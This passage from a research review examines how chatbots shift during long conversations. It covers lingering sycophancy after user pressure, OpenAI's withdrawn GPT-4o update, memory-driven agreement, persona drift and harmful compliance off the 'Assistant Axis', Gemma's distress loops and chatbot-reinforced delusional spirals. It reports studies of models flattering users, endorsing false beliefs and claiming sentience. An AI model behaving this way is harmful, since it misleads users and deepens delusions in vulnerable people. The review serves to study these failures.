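| Mistral 7B | MMLU-Pro | 9.1% | 91.5% | 75.0% |

On average, the request undid about 60% of the shift in these eight cases. The remaining shift still changed answers. After pressure and reset, Mistral 7B wrongly answered 80.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions it had got right without pressure.

Agreement can therefore outlast the pressure that caused it. Controls make simpler explanations unlikely. User pressure left a gap of 0.30, compared with 0.05 to 0.17 when the context contained the false claim but no user pressed it, and no gap after neutral conversations of similar length. When Shnaidman shuffled the option letters, the models still favoured the same wrong answer under its new letter.

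Shnaidman also tried other ways of restoring the original behaviour and counted how many of the 14 model-benchmark pairs recovered fully. An ordinary reset, a retraction by the user ("I was wrong earlier") and a stronger system instruction each worked for 2 pairs. Asking the model to verify its answer worked for 3. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked for 11, and removing it worked for all 14. The standard for full recovery was strict, with a maximum gap of 0.025, and some of the failures were small. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, had a gap of 0.037 on TruthfulQA.

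Full recovery after deletion shows that the agreement depended on the context, but not that the model's own concessions sustained it. The context still held both the user's false claims and the replies that accepted them, and Shnaidman says the experiment cannot separate their influences. By this report's definitions, the result may be a one-off prompting effect whose cause was still in the context. Researchers could separate the influence of the claims from that of the replies by keeping the user's messages but replacing the model's replies with ones that disagree, and then doing the reverse. They would also need to continue the conversation after the reset, because one answer can't show whether the leftover agreement fades, holds steady or grows.

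Another result is evidence against gradual build-up. Shnaidman removed the pressure turns step by step in five of the pairs with large gaps. The average gap was 0.462 with all the pressure turns present and still 0.278, or 60% as large, with only the weak suggestion left. Much of the influence came from the first push, as in the four-turn conversations that Yang and colleagues studied.

Shnaidman also reduced the leftover agreement without deleting any of the conversation. Adding trusted evidence built from the benchmark's own answers raised average accuracy across all 14 pairs from 36.8% to 92.9%. This is an upper limit, since a real user seldom has an answer key. The tested models are also small by current standards, and the larger Qwen models almost recovered on TruthfulQA after a simple request. It is an open question whether leading models of 2026 show a similar gap.

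A neutral message is also a useful comparison in pressure tests. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), the researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then had the user either oppose it or remark, "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening". After the neutral remark, OLMo 3 7B abandoned the verdict with an average probability of 46% at the end of its first stage of pre-training. Without that comparison, all of this wavering would have counted as sycophancy. However, because the researchers supplied the verdicts, the model may have been less likely to keep them than its own answers.

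### When a model is right to change its mind

Models sometimes improve their answers when a user objects. *PARROT* (2025) reports that an earlier benchmark, SycEval, found sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but that most of these were changes from a wrong answer to a right one. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude also changed its answer more often when its first answer was wrong. The rate reached 50% by the fourth turn, compared with about 10% when its first answer was right. An objection seems to have more effect when the model has less reason to be confident.

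In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, even though the question contains no information about the correct answer. Explicit false claims changed 15–34%. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that even an uninformative challenge can help a model correct itself if the model has room to reason before it answers. Whether a challenge leads to useful correction or harmful yielding therefore depends partly on how long the reply may be.

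Measures against sycophancy can also overcorrect. *Room to Reconsider* cites an analysis in which adjusting a model's activations along a "sycophancy direction" also suppressed agreement with users who were right. Benchmarks can reward this overcorrection. *FIGS* notes that the user in SYCON-Bench never offers a valid reason to change position, so a model that ignored every argument would get a perfect score.

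### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback can also make a model agreeable through training. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy to human preference data. Post-training often rewards replies that people rate highly, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

The best-known case is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI intended the update to make the model's default personality more intuitive, but withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable". A copy of the announcement on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

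In a second, more specific post, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", according to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it did not isolate the effect of each change.

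This feedback loop changed the model's weights, like the one that spread mentions of goblins through OpenAI's later models. As a result, the updated model was more agreeable from the first message of every conversation. Feedback within a conversation affects only chats that contain it. The GPT-4o episode is therefore evidence about a model's default behaviour and does not show that a conversation can settle into an attractor.

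Training on human preferences cannot be the only source of sycophancy, because models yield to users before they receive it. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, the pre-trained OLMo 3 7B was 54 percentage points more likely to abandon its verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. But Hong and colleagues found that post-training made some small models much more sycophantic. In debates, the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B kept its position at the second turn 94% of the time, compared with 45% for the chat version. The difference almost disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

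Comparisons with pre-trained models need care because a model that is only repeating itself can appear to hold firm. Tang and colleagues found that the pre-trained OLMo 3 7B often got stuck on a fixed reply. If that reply happened to contain the correct position, SPINE counted the model as resisting the user.

### Memory and user profiles

Memory features add stored notes to the context of new chats, so a model's agreement with a user can carry over from one conversation to the next without any change to its weights.

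Jain and colleagues tested the effect with 38 students at US colleges, who used a chatbot for their ordinary questions over two weeks and sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, all cases in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's full chat history, or with a short memory profile condensed from that history.

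| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

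For three of the models, a brief profile had a much larger effect than the whole history it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the reply, given with the profile, may matter more than the information about the user. If so, much of the effect lasts only for one chat and returns because the product repeats the instruction at the start of the next. Giving the models the same profile without the instruction would test this.

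Some of the effect of a long history did not depend on the user. Unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The students also judged whether explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Giving the model a student's chat history made no significant difference overall, but when the model could accurately infer the student's politics from that history, its explanations moved about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to the student's views on a four-point scale. This kind of agreement is harder to notice than praise because the explanations don't include any statement that the user is right.

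Each model answered each dilemma in a single reply, and nobody argued with it. The results therefore show that a profile can make a model more agreeable at the outset, but not that the agreement grows. For the agreement to sustain itself, the product would have to save notes based on the model's sycophantic replies, and those notes would have to make the next conversation even more sycophantic. Jain and colleagues did not feed any replies back into the profiles. Starting a new chat was the only remedy that worked for every model in Shnaidman's experiment, but it would not break such a loop, because the new chat would begin with the stored profile.

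## Why do models leave their usual character in long conversations?

In persona drift, a model gradually moves away from its trained default character during a conversation. A chatbot that began as a polite assistant may later claim to have feelings, encourage a user's delusion or berate itself for getting a sum wrong. Researchers also use the term when a model slips out of a character that a developer assigned to it, though in that case the model usually moves back towards its default character.

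### How assigned characters fade

In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." To check whether a copy still followed its prompt, they went back to each round, replaced the other copy's message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program. Across 200 conversations, the tested copy followed its own instruction less and less over the eight rounds. It also gradually adopted the other copy's instruction, which it could only pick up from that copy's messages.

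Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. The weights add up to 1, so the weight given to later text leaves less for the system prompt. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 2.5% in a 4,000-token one. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share instead stayed almost constant within each reply and dropped sharply between turns. This suggests that new text from the other speaker weakens the prompt's influence more than length alone does.

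The researchers acknowledge that this shows only that drift and fading attention occur together. However, a method that increased attention to the system prompt preserved the instruction with less loss of performance than two alternatives, which makes it more plausible that fading attention helps cause drift.

Newer models still lose assigned characters. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. When the software repeated the student's full description three times during the conversation, the final average was 13.2, so the reminders slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Part of the decline may come from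 the subject matter, because a student who has finished describing a bad lesson has less reason to mention losing focus.

A drop in symptoms doesn't show what behaviour the model is moving towards. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) measured this by comparing each assigned style with the same model's default. They wrote 100 user scripts of 100 messages each and replayed them to three models with a prompt to be sarcastic, a prompt to be cold and impersonal, or no added prompt. A judge model scored the replies on 7-point scales for qualities such as empathy and rudeness. The table shows the average distance between the assigned style and the default, early and late in the conversations.

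| Model | Sarcastic, early → late | Cold, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

In every case the model moved towards its own default, although Gemini's sarcasm barely weakened. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so this shift did not depend on the two speakers influencing each other. The sarcastic style faded more than twice as much in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment.

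A model can also lose its assigned character because the software running it drops the instructions that set that character. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) cites reports that several programs for running AI agents lose their system-level instructions when a user resumes an old session.

### How the Assistant Axis measures a model's character

The default character might itself be an attractor if it reliably pulls models back, but models sometimes leave it without being instructed to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, to measure how far it had moved from its default character. They studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

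Their procedure had five steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, oracle and ghost, and used another model to write five system prompts for each.
2. They asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They also collected replies to these questions from the model in its default character.
3. A judge model removed replies that did not play the role. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining replies, which gave a "role vector", a long list of numbers representing the role.
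4. They applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.
5. They calculated the difference between the default character and the roles:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the role vectors

The position of a reply along the axis is its projection:

position = (average activation of the reply · axis) / length of the axis

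Suppose that activations had only two numbers. If the default assistant averaged (6, 1) and the roles averaged (2, 1), the axis would be the difference, (4, 0). A reply with activations of (3, 5) would have a position of (3 × 4 + 5 × 0)/4, or 3, which is closer to the roles' 2 than to the assistant's 6. The reply's second number wouldn't affect its position because the assistant and the roles have the same average for that number.

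The principal component analysis did not use the default replies, so it provides a check on this definition. In all three models, the main direction of variation ran from roles like consultant and reviewer to roles like bard and ghost. The default assistant was only 3% of the range from one end, but it was nearer the middle on the next nine components. The Assistant Axis was similar to this main direction, with a cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) above 0.71 at the middle layer.

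The axis leaves out much of what happens in a conversation. All the role components together explained only 19–34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. Much of the rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar.

### What lies away from the assistant?

To test whether the axis they had measured affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues used activation steering to push the models along it while the models generated text. They gave the models professional roles and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, a Qwen model told to be an economist still described itself as a language model made by Alibaba. When they steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

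Qwen tended to take on human identities with invented lives, Gemma tended to take on nonhuman ones with software-like names, and Llama did both about equally. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to theatrical, mystical prose. This resembles Claude Opus 4's "spiritual bliss", but Lu and colleagues did not test Claude, and strong steering may push activations well beyond what occurs in conversation.

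The contrast between helpful and mystical characters seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered pre-trained versions of Gemma and Llama towards the assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" by describing the work of a therapist or consultant, and less often by describing a religious or spiritual purpose. This fits Marks and colleagues' proposal that post-training refines a character the model could already play.

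### Which conversations cause drift?

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI to see whether models move along the axis without steering. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject, and repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each playing the user. The tested model had no system prompt.

The models drifted only slightly from the assistant end during coding and writing. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of their own nature. The pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users, so it is unlikely to be specific to one pairing. The researchers then grouped the user messages that came before the most and least assistant-like replies.

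| Effect | Kind of message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the model away | Pressing it to reflect on itself | Accusing it of hiding behind its training |
| Moves the model away | Demanding an account of its experience | Asking what the air tastes like when its tokens run out |
| Moves the model away | Asking for a particular literary voice | Wanting a text to be rougher and more ironic |
| Moves the model away | Revealing emotional vulnerability | Describing shaking hands at a pottery class |
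| Keeps the model close | Setting a limited task | Asking for a quick checklist |
| Keeps the model close | Asking a technical question | Checking whether a calculation introduces bias |
| Keeps the model close | Asking for edits | Wanting a draft to use fewer buzzwords |

Models leave their usual character partly because users ask them to. A model asked for an ironic voice, for example, has to sound less like a standard assistant.

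### Does drift build up by itself?

The models may have moved because each new message called for a different kind of reply, or because their own earlier replies moved them further in the same direction. Lu and colleagues tested how well the latest user message predicted this movement. They converted about 15,000 messages per model into embeddings, then used these to predict the next reply's position on the Assistant Axis and its change in position from the previous reply.

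R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the model's position but only 0.10 for the change in position. The paper concludes that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

To see why the two scores can differ so much, suppose that a typical assistant position is 8 and that the user switches from coding to philosophy in the third message.

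| | Coding | Coding | Philosophy | Philosophy | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position if the latest message decides it | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Position if each message adds a push | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

In the first row, every philosophical message leads to a position of 3, but the change is −5 the first time and 0 after that, so the message predicts the position much better than the change. In the second row, every philosophical message lowers the position by 1, but the position depends on how many came before, so the message predicts the change better. The results from Lu and colleagues look more like the first row, which is evidence against steady momentum.

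They caution that the user's message depends on the earlier conversation. A simulated user who asks about the model's inner life may be responding to a strange remark the model just made. The latest message then carries information about the model's earlier replies, and the calculation counts their influence as the user's.

The score for position may also be higher because the predictions covered coding, writing, therapy and philosophy together. Recognising that a message comes from a therapy conversation would be enough to predict a less assistant-like reply, whatever was keeping the model in that position.

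The first row (3, 3, 3) could also come from a self-sustaining state, if the first philosophical message moved the model into a new state and its own replies then kept it there. The two explanations predict different positions only if the user goes back to coding. A model that follows the latest message would then return to 8, while one in a self-sustaining state would stay near 3, at least for a while. Each simulated conversation had a single subject, so this experiment included few such tests.

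One case study by Lu and colleagues comes closer to showing an attractor. They told Qwen to play an unethical character, which moved it far from the assistant end. Questions about the character's background moved it further away, and requests for ordinary explanations brought it back. After enough explanations, Qwen refused a harmful request in half of the reruns, although it had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests. Lu and colleagues describe this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". But requests for explanations normally keep models in their usual character, so the user may have steered Qwen back. The evidence also comes from a single conversation.

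### Is distance from the assistant harmful?

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model behaves worse when it is less assistant-like. They gave a model one of the 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models. Distance therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies.

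Harmfulness also depends on the role, since demons gave more harmful replies than angels even though both are about equally far from the assistant. Harmful replies were very rare at the assistant end. Distance seems to make bad behaviour possible but not inevitable. The experiment assigned the roles directly, so it provides little evidence about whether gradual drift is equally risky.

### Drift after long coding sessions

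Coding kept the models in the Lu study in character, but a long coding session may still affect how a model later talks about itself. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of real sessions, some of them thousands of steps long, and asked questions on a separate copy so that the session was unaffected. When asked about its favourite programming language, a model might choose Python after the real session but say it had no preferences after meaningless filler text of the same length.

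A judge model scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. In one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after filler text. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 points lower, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In a September 2026 extension, the gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6.

The measured size of the effect depends heavily on which model is judging. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap across 57 sessions was only 0.165 points, and judges from five model families disagreed on whether it was positive or negative. Simple counts of hedging phrases, stated preferences and other text features also show a shift, so it probably isn't an artifact of the judging. But in the 23-model comparison, every model was continuing a transcript written by Claude, and many may have been copying its style.

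The shift was already present at the first checkpoint and weakened slightly afterwards, so it doesn't look like gradual drift. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that real working material changes a model's style almost immediately. The shift also persisted when the software replaced older parts of a session with a summary. On average, the gap changed by 0.03 points across 169 replacements. A one-off prompting effect would explain most of this, because each snapshot still contained plenty of working material.

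### Distress after repeated rejection

Some models leave their usual character when a user keeps telling them they are wrong. Futurism reported in 2025 that Google's Gemini had been expressing self-loathing while working on users' projects and had told one technology founder "I quit".

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) reproduced this behaviour in Gemini and in Gemma, Google's family of open models. They gave nine models tasks, including impossible number puzzles, and rejected every answer, often with a neutral "No, that's not right. Try again." A judge model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. These scores describe the wording and do not show whether a model feels anything.

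Over eight turns, Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 to 5.5, and more than 70% of its conversations scored 5 or higher. Every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families scored that high in less than 1% of conversations. Gemma's most extreme replies degenerated into capital letters and strings of crying emoji, while the highest-scoring replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained little more than an occasional "ugh".

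The difference in how often models become frustrated seems to come from post-training. Soligo and colleagues took the openings of frustrated replies, rephrased them and had pre-trained and post-trained models complete them. The pre-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved similarly. When the opening was still neutral, the post-trained Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for the pre-trained Gemma and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

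*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also found a difference between the model families after training them on distressed replies with only some of the added parameters allowed to change. When 15–25% of those parameters could change, Gemma's replies became as distressed as when all of them could, but Qwen's and OLMo's did not. Gemma apparently needed less training because it already had a tendency towards distress.

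The pressure never stopped, as in most of the sycophancy tests, so the rise over eight turns does not show that the distress causes more distress. In a more informative experiment, Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer calm replies, which cut its rate of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. They then gave it extremely frustrated replies with the last 200 tokens removed and had it write the endings. Its endings were still highly frustrated 38% of the time, about as often as the pre-trained Gemma's, and no model they tested recovered consistently.

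The model hardly ever became distressed by itself, but it often stayed distressed when it continued text that was already distressed. This is good evidence that the pattern sustains itself, at least over a short stretch. However, the model was finishing a reply that had already begun, and a sudden return to calm in the middle of a breakdown would be unusual in almost any text.

The distress seems easier to interrupt across turns. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), frustration also built up with each rejection but fell almost to zero when the model replied to a neutral message. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message matters most, and is evidence against a state that persists after the pressure stops.

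The recovery may have been incomplete, because the model still reported negative feelings when asked, though those reports might only reflect the many failures in the transcript. The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that estimate a property such as frustration from a model's activations. When a probe's reading was one standard deviation higher, the model's odds of later breaking a rule were about 1.3 times as high. The frustration visible in its text did not predict rule-breaking, so a calm reply is weak evidence that the rejections no longer affect the model.

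## What happens when the user and the model reinforce each other?

The user's latest message strongly influences how a model behaves, but in most experiments so far, researchers wrote that message in advance or had another model write it. A real user also changes during a conversation. Suppose a user mentions, half seriously, a pattern in some numbers, and the chatbot calls it a striking insight. The user returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot builds on that too.

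Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) call this mutual reinforcement "bidirectional belief amplification" in *Technological folie à deux*. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, in which one person's false belief grows stronger through contact with the other.

### Why a pair can go further than either party

Imagine that we could measure how strongly each party's messages lean towards a false idea. In every round, each party keeps half of its own previous lean and adds 0.6 times the other's:

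user's next lean = 0.5 × user's lean + 0.6 × chatbot's lean

chatbot's next lean = 0.5 × chatbot's lean + 0.6 × user's lean

These numbers are invented. The user starts with a lean of 1 and the chatbot with a lean of 0.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, if the chatbot never leans | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chatbot, if a script fixes the user's lean at 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
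| User, if both adapt | 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Chatbot, if both adapt | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.57 |

The user loses interest when their partner is neutral, and the chatbot's lean levels off when the user follows a script. When both adapt, their shared lean soon grows by a factor of 1.1 (0.5 + 0.6) each round, until something outside this simple model limits it.

A test with a scripted user measures only the chatbot's response to the user, but the user's response to the chatbot matters just as much. If this chatbot still adds 0.6 times the user's lean, the shared idea grows if the user adds more than about 0.42 times the chatbot's lean and fades if the user adds less. The same chatbot could therefore be harmless for some users but not others.

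### Can a flattering chatbot mislead a rational user?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled this loop for a user who draws perfectly logical conclusions from what she reads. The conversation concerns one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous. In the model they are safe, but the user starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

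1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each points to safety with probability 3/5 and to danger with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
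4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

A report of danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so each one multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. One such report takes her confidence from 50% to 60%, and a second takes it to 69%. Once she has received 12 more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% confident. Chandra and colleagues call reaching that level within 100 rounds a "catastrophic delusional spiral".

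The feedback comes from the link between her belief and the next report. If p is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous, then:

chance that the next report points to danger = πp + 0.4(1 − π)

Her belief tends to drift towards the falsehood when this chance is above 50%, which happens when p is greater than 0.4 + 0.1/π. If the chatbot flatters her in half of its replies (π = 0.5), she tends to become certain of the falsehood when her confidence in it is above 60%, and to learn the truth when it is below that. The conversation then has two attractors, each with its own basin. If π is below 1/6, only the truth is an attractor, because even a convinced user tends to drift back towards it.

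Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy (π). The share of users who spiralled rose from almost zero with an impartial chatbot to half with one that always flattered, and the increase was already significant at π = 0.1. However, this share includes anyone who reached 99% confidence at any point, and at π = 0.1 most of them would later recover.

The researchers roughly estimate π at 50–70% for real models, based on the SycEval benchmark. This estimate is probably too high for this purpose, because SycEval also counted useful corrections as sycophancy.

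The first of two remedies tested was a chatbot that could select evidence but not invent it. When the user voices a worry about vaccines, a flattering chatbot of this kind can find a true report of danger 64% of the time, compared with 40% for one that picks at random. With this restriction, spirals became less common but did not disappear.

The second remedy was to warn the user, who then estimated the chatbot's sycophancy from its replies. This reduced spirals much further, though they remained more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery was easier to detect. The truthful chatbot caused more spirals in warned users than the inventive one did, probably because selective evidence is harder to recognise than made-up evidence.

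If a warned user starts undecided and understands how the chatbot works, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% confident in a falsehood to 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The high rates in the first simulation therefore depend on the user mistakenly trusting the chatbot, even though she otherwise reasons perfectly.

The model leaves out most of a real user's life, including her feelings and any friends, doctors or newspapers she might consult. The simulated user also starts undecided, at 50%, whereas most people would already have a view on whether they had discovered faster-than-light travel. Chandra and colleagues say that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals less common. The chatbot is simplified too, because its replies do not depend on what it said before. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) gives the user's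 personality a larger role. It describes how a user's liking for flattery and the chatbot's sycophancy can together create two stable opinions, one of them delusional.

### What do real chat logs show?

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published analysis of such conversations. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The participants came from a public survey, a support organisation called the Human Line Project, and referrals by journalists. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

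A language model labelled each message using 28 categories, and its labels matched the majority judgement of human raters 77.9% of the time. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. It also labelled 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as claiming that the user or their ideas had great significance, and 21.2% as suggesting that the chatbot was sentient. One participant started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

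The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample can't show how common delusional spirals are, or whether chatbots behave differently in them than in ordinary long conversations. It also can't show which behaviour causes which. For example, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but people already attached to a chatbot would probably both say such things and keep talking.

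Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same data to ask who influences whom. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later endorsements more likely, and this push fades with time:

log-odds of an endorsement = baseline + all the pushes still in effect

push remaining after n turns = β × 2^(−n/h)

Here β is the initial strength of the push, and h is its half-life, counted in turns of the speaker it affects. The table's last column shows how much the pushes of each kind added to the log-odds of an average message.

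| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life (h) | Average total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 turns | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 turns | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 turns | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 turns | 1.09 |

A user's endorsement strongly affects the chatbot, but 95% of the effect is gone after two replies. The chatbot's own endorsements affect it for longer and add up, so they have the greatest total effect. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. Their model fitted the data significantly worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user, which is evidence that chatbots do more than echo what users already believe.

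If the flywheel description is right, it supports the claim that the pattern sustains itself, and it identifies an influence missing from the model by Chandra and colleagues. But the chatbot's apparent influence on itself could have another cause. A long discussion of a secret physics theory will contain many endorsements in a row, whatever keeps the discussion going, and the statistical model would attribute some of them to the chatbot's earlier messages.

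The labelling may also exaggerate the connections between messages. The language model that labelled each message also read the three before it, so one delusional message could have made the ones after it look delusional. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which messages predict later ones, not which ones cause them. An experiment could test for causation, but they rule it out because inducing delusions in people would be unethical.

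### How common are these cases?

Clinical records cover patients who did not volunteer for a study of chatbot harm. According to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center found 73 patients whose records mentioned AI. For 28 of them, contact with a chatbot had worsened their condition and their grasp of reality. That was 0.013% of everyone who had received psychiatric care at the centre.

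The researchers judged that in 18 of the 28 cases the chatbot had amplified ideas that were already distorted. They judged that it had become the subject of the delusion in six cases, triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in three, and helped to construct the delusion in one. Amplifying a user's existing ideas fits a feedback loop better than implanting a delusion in someone with no such ideas.

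Dolan reports in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (2026) that 61% of these patients were having their first psychotic episode. Among patients whose use of AI was neutral, such as looking up recipes, the figure was 17.6%, according to Kommersant. The difference might mean that people are most vulnerable early in an illness, or that they turn to chatbots when they first have strange experiences they cannot explain.

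The 0.013% figure is not a reliable estimate of frequency because it leaves out people who never sought treatment and patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots or didn't write down the answer. Moore and colleagues cite another review of psychiatric notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper, but these came from people who contacted a support group, and we can't calculate a rate without knowing the size of the population they came from.

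AI companies can see far more conversations, but their published figures often measure something other than mutual reinforcement. Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective", a category that includes advice, emotional support and companionship. Most of these conversations may do no harm. Moore and colleagues also warn that automated estimates can miss euphemisms or mistake role-play for sincere statements. They want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases.

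### What can simulated users show?

Researchers can study the loop without endangering anyone by having a language model play the user. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 10-turn conversations between GPT-4o-mini and simulated users with different levels of paranoia. Each conversation was about a worrying event at work. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The researchers caution that simulated users can reveal little about how people think, so the results are mainly evidence that the chatbot adapts to a paranoid user.

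Sam Paech created Spiral-Bench in 2025 to test how strongly chatbots reinforce a user's delusions. As The Decoder describes in *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the open model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. At launch, GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points for safety, while a version of DeepSeek R1 scored 22.4.

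Spiral-Bench scores depend on who plays the user. *AI Induced Psychosis* (Hua, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 did poorly on Spiral-Bench but well with a different set of simulated users. In Spiral-Bench, Kimi K2 plays the user and adapts to the chatbot's replies, but it has been instructed to be easily influenced. The benchmark therefore tests how a chatbot treats a user who is already gullible, and can't measure how readily the chatbot would make a real person more so.

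*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used more structured scenarios, in which delusional themes developed over 12 turns. All eight models it tested tended to confirm the delusions. This kind of design makes models easy to compare because they face much the same conversation. But the user follows a planned course, so they can't become more convinced after a flattering reply or calm down after a sceptical one.

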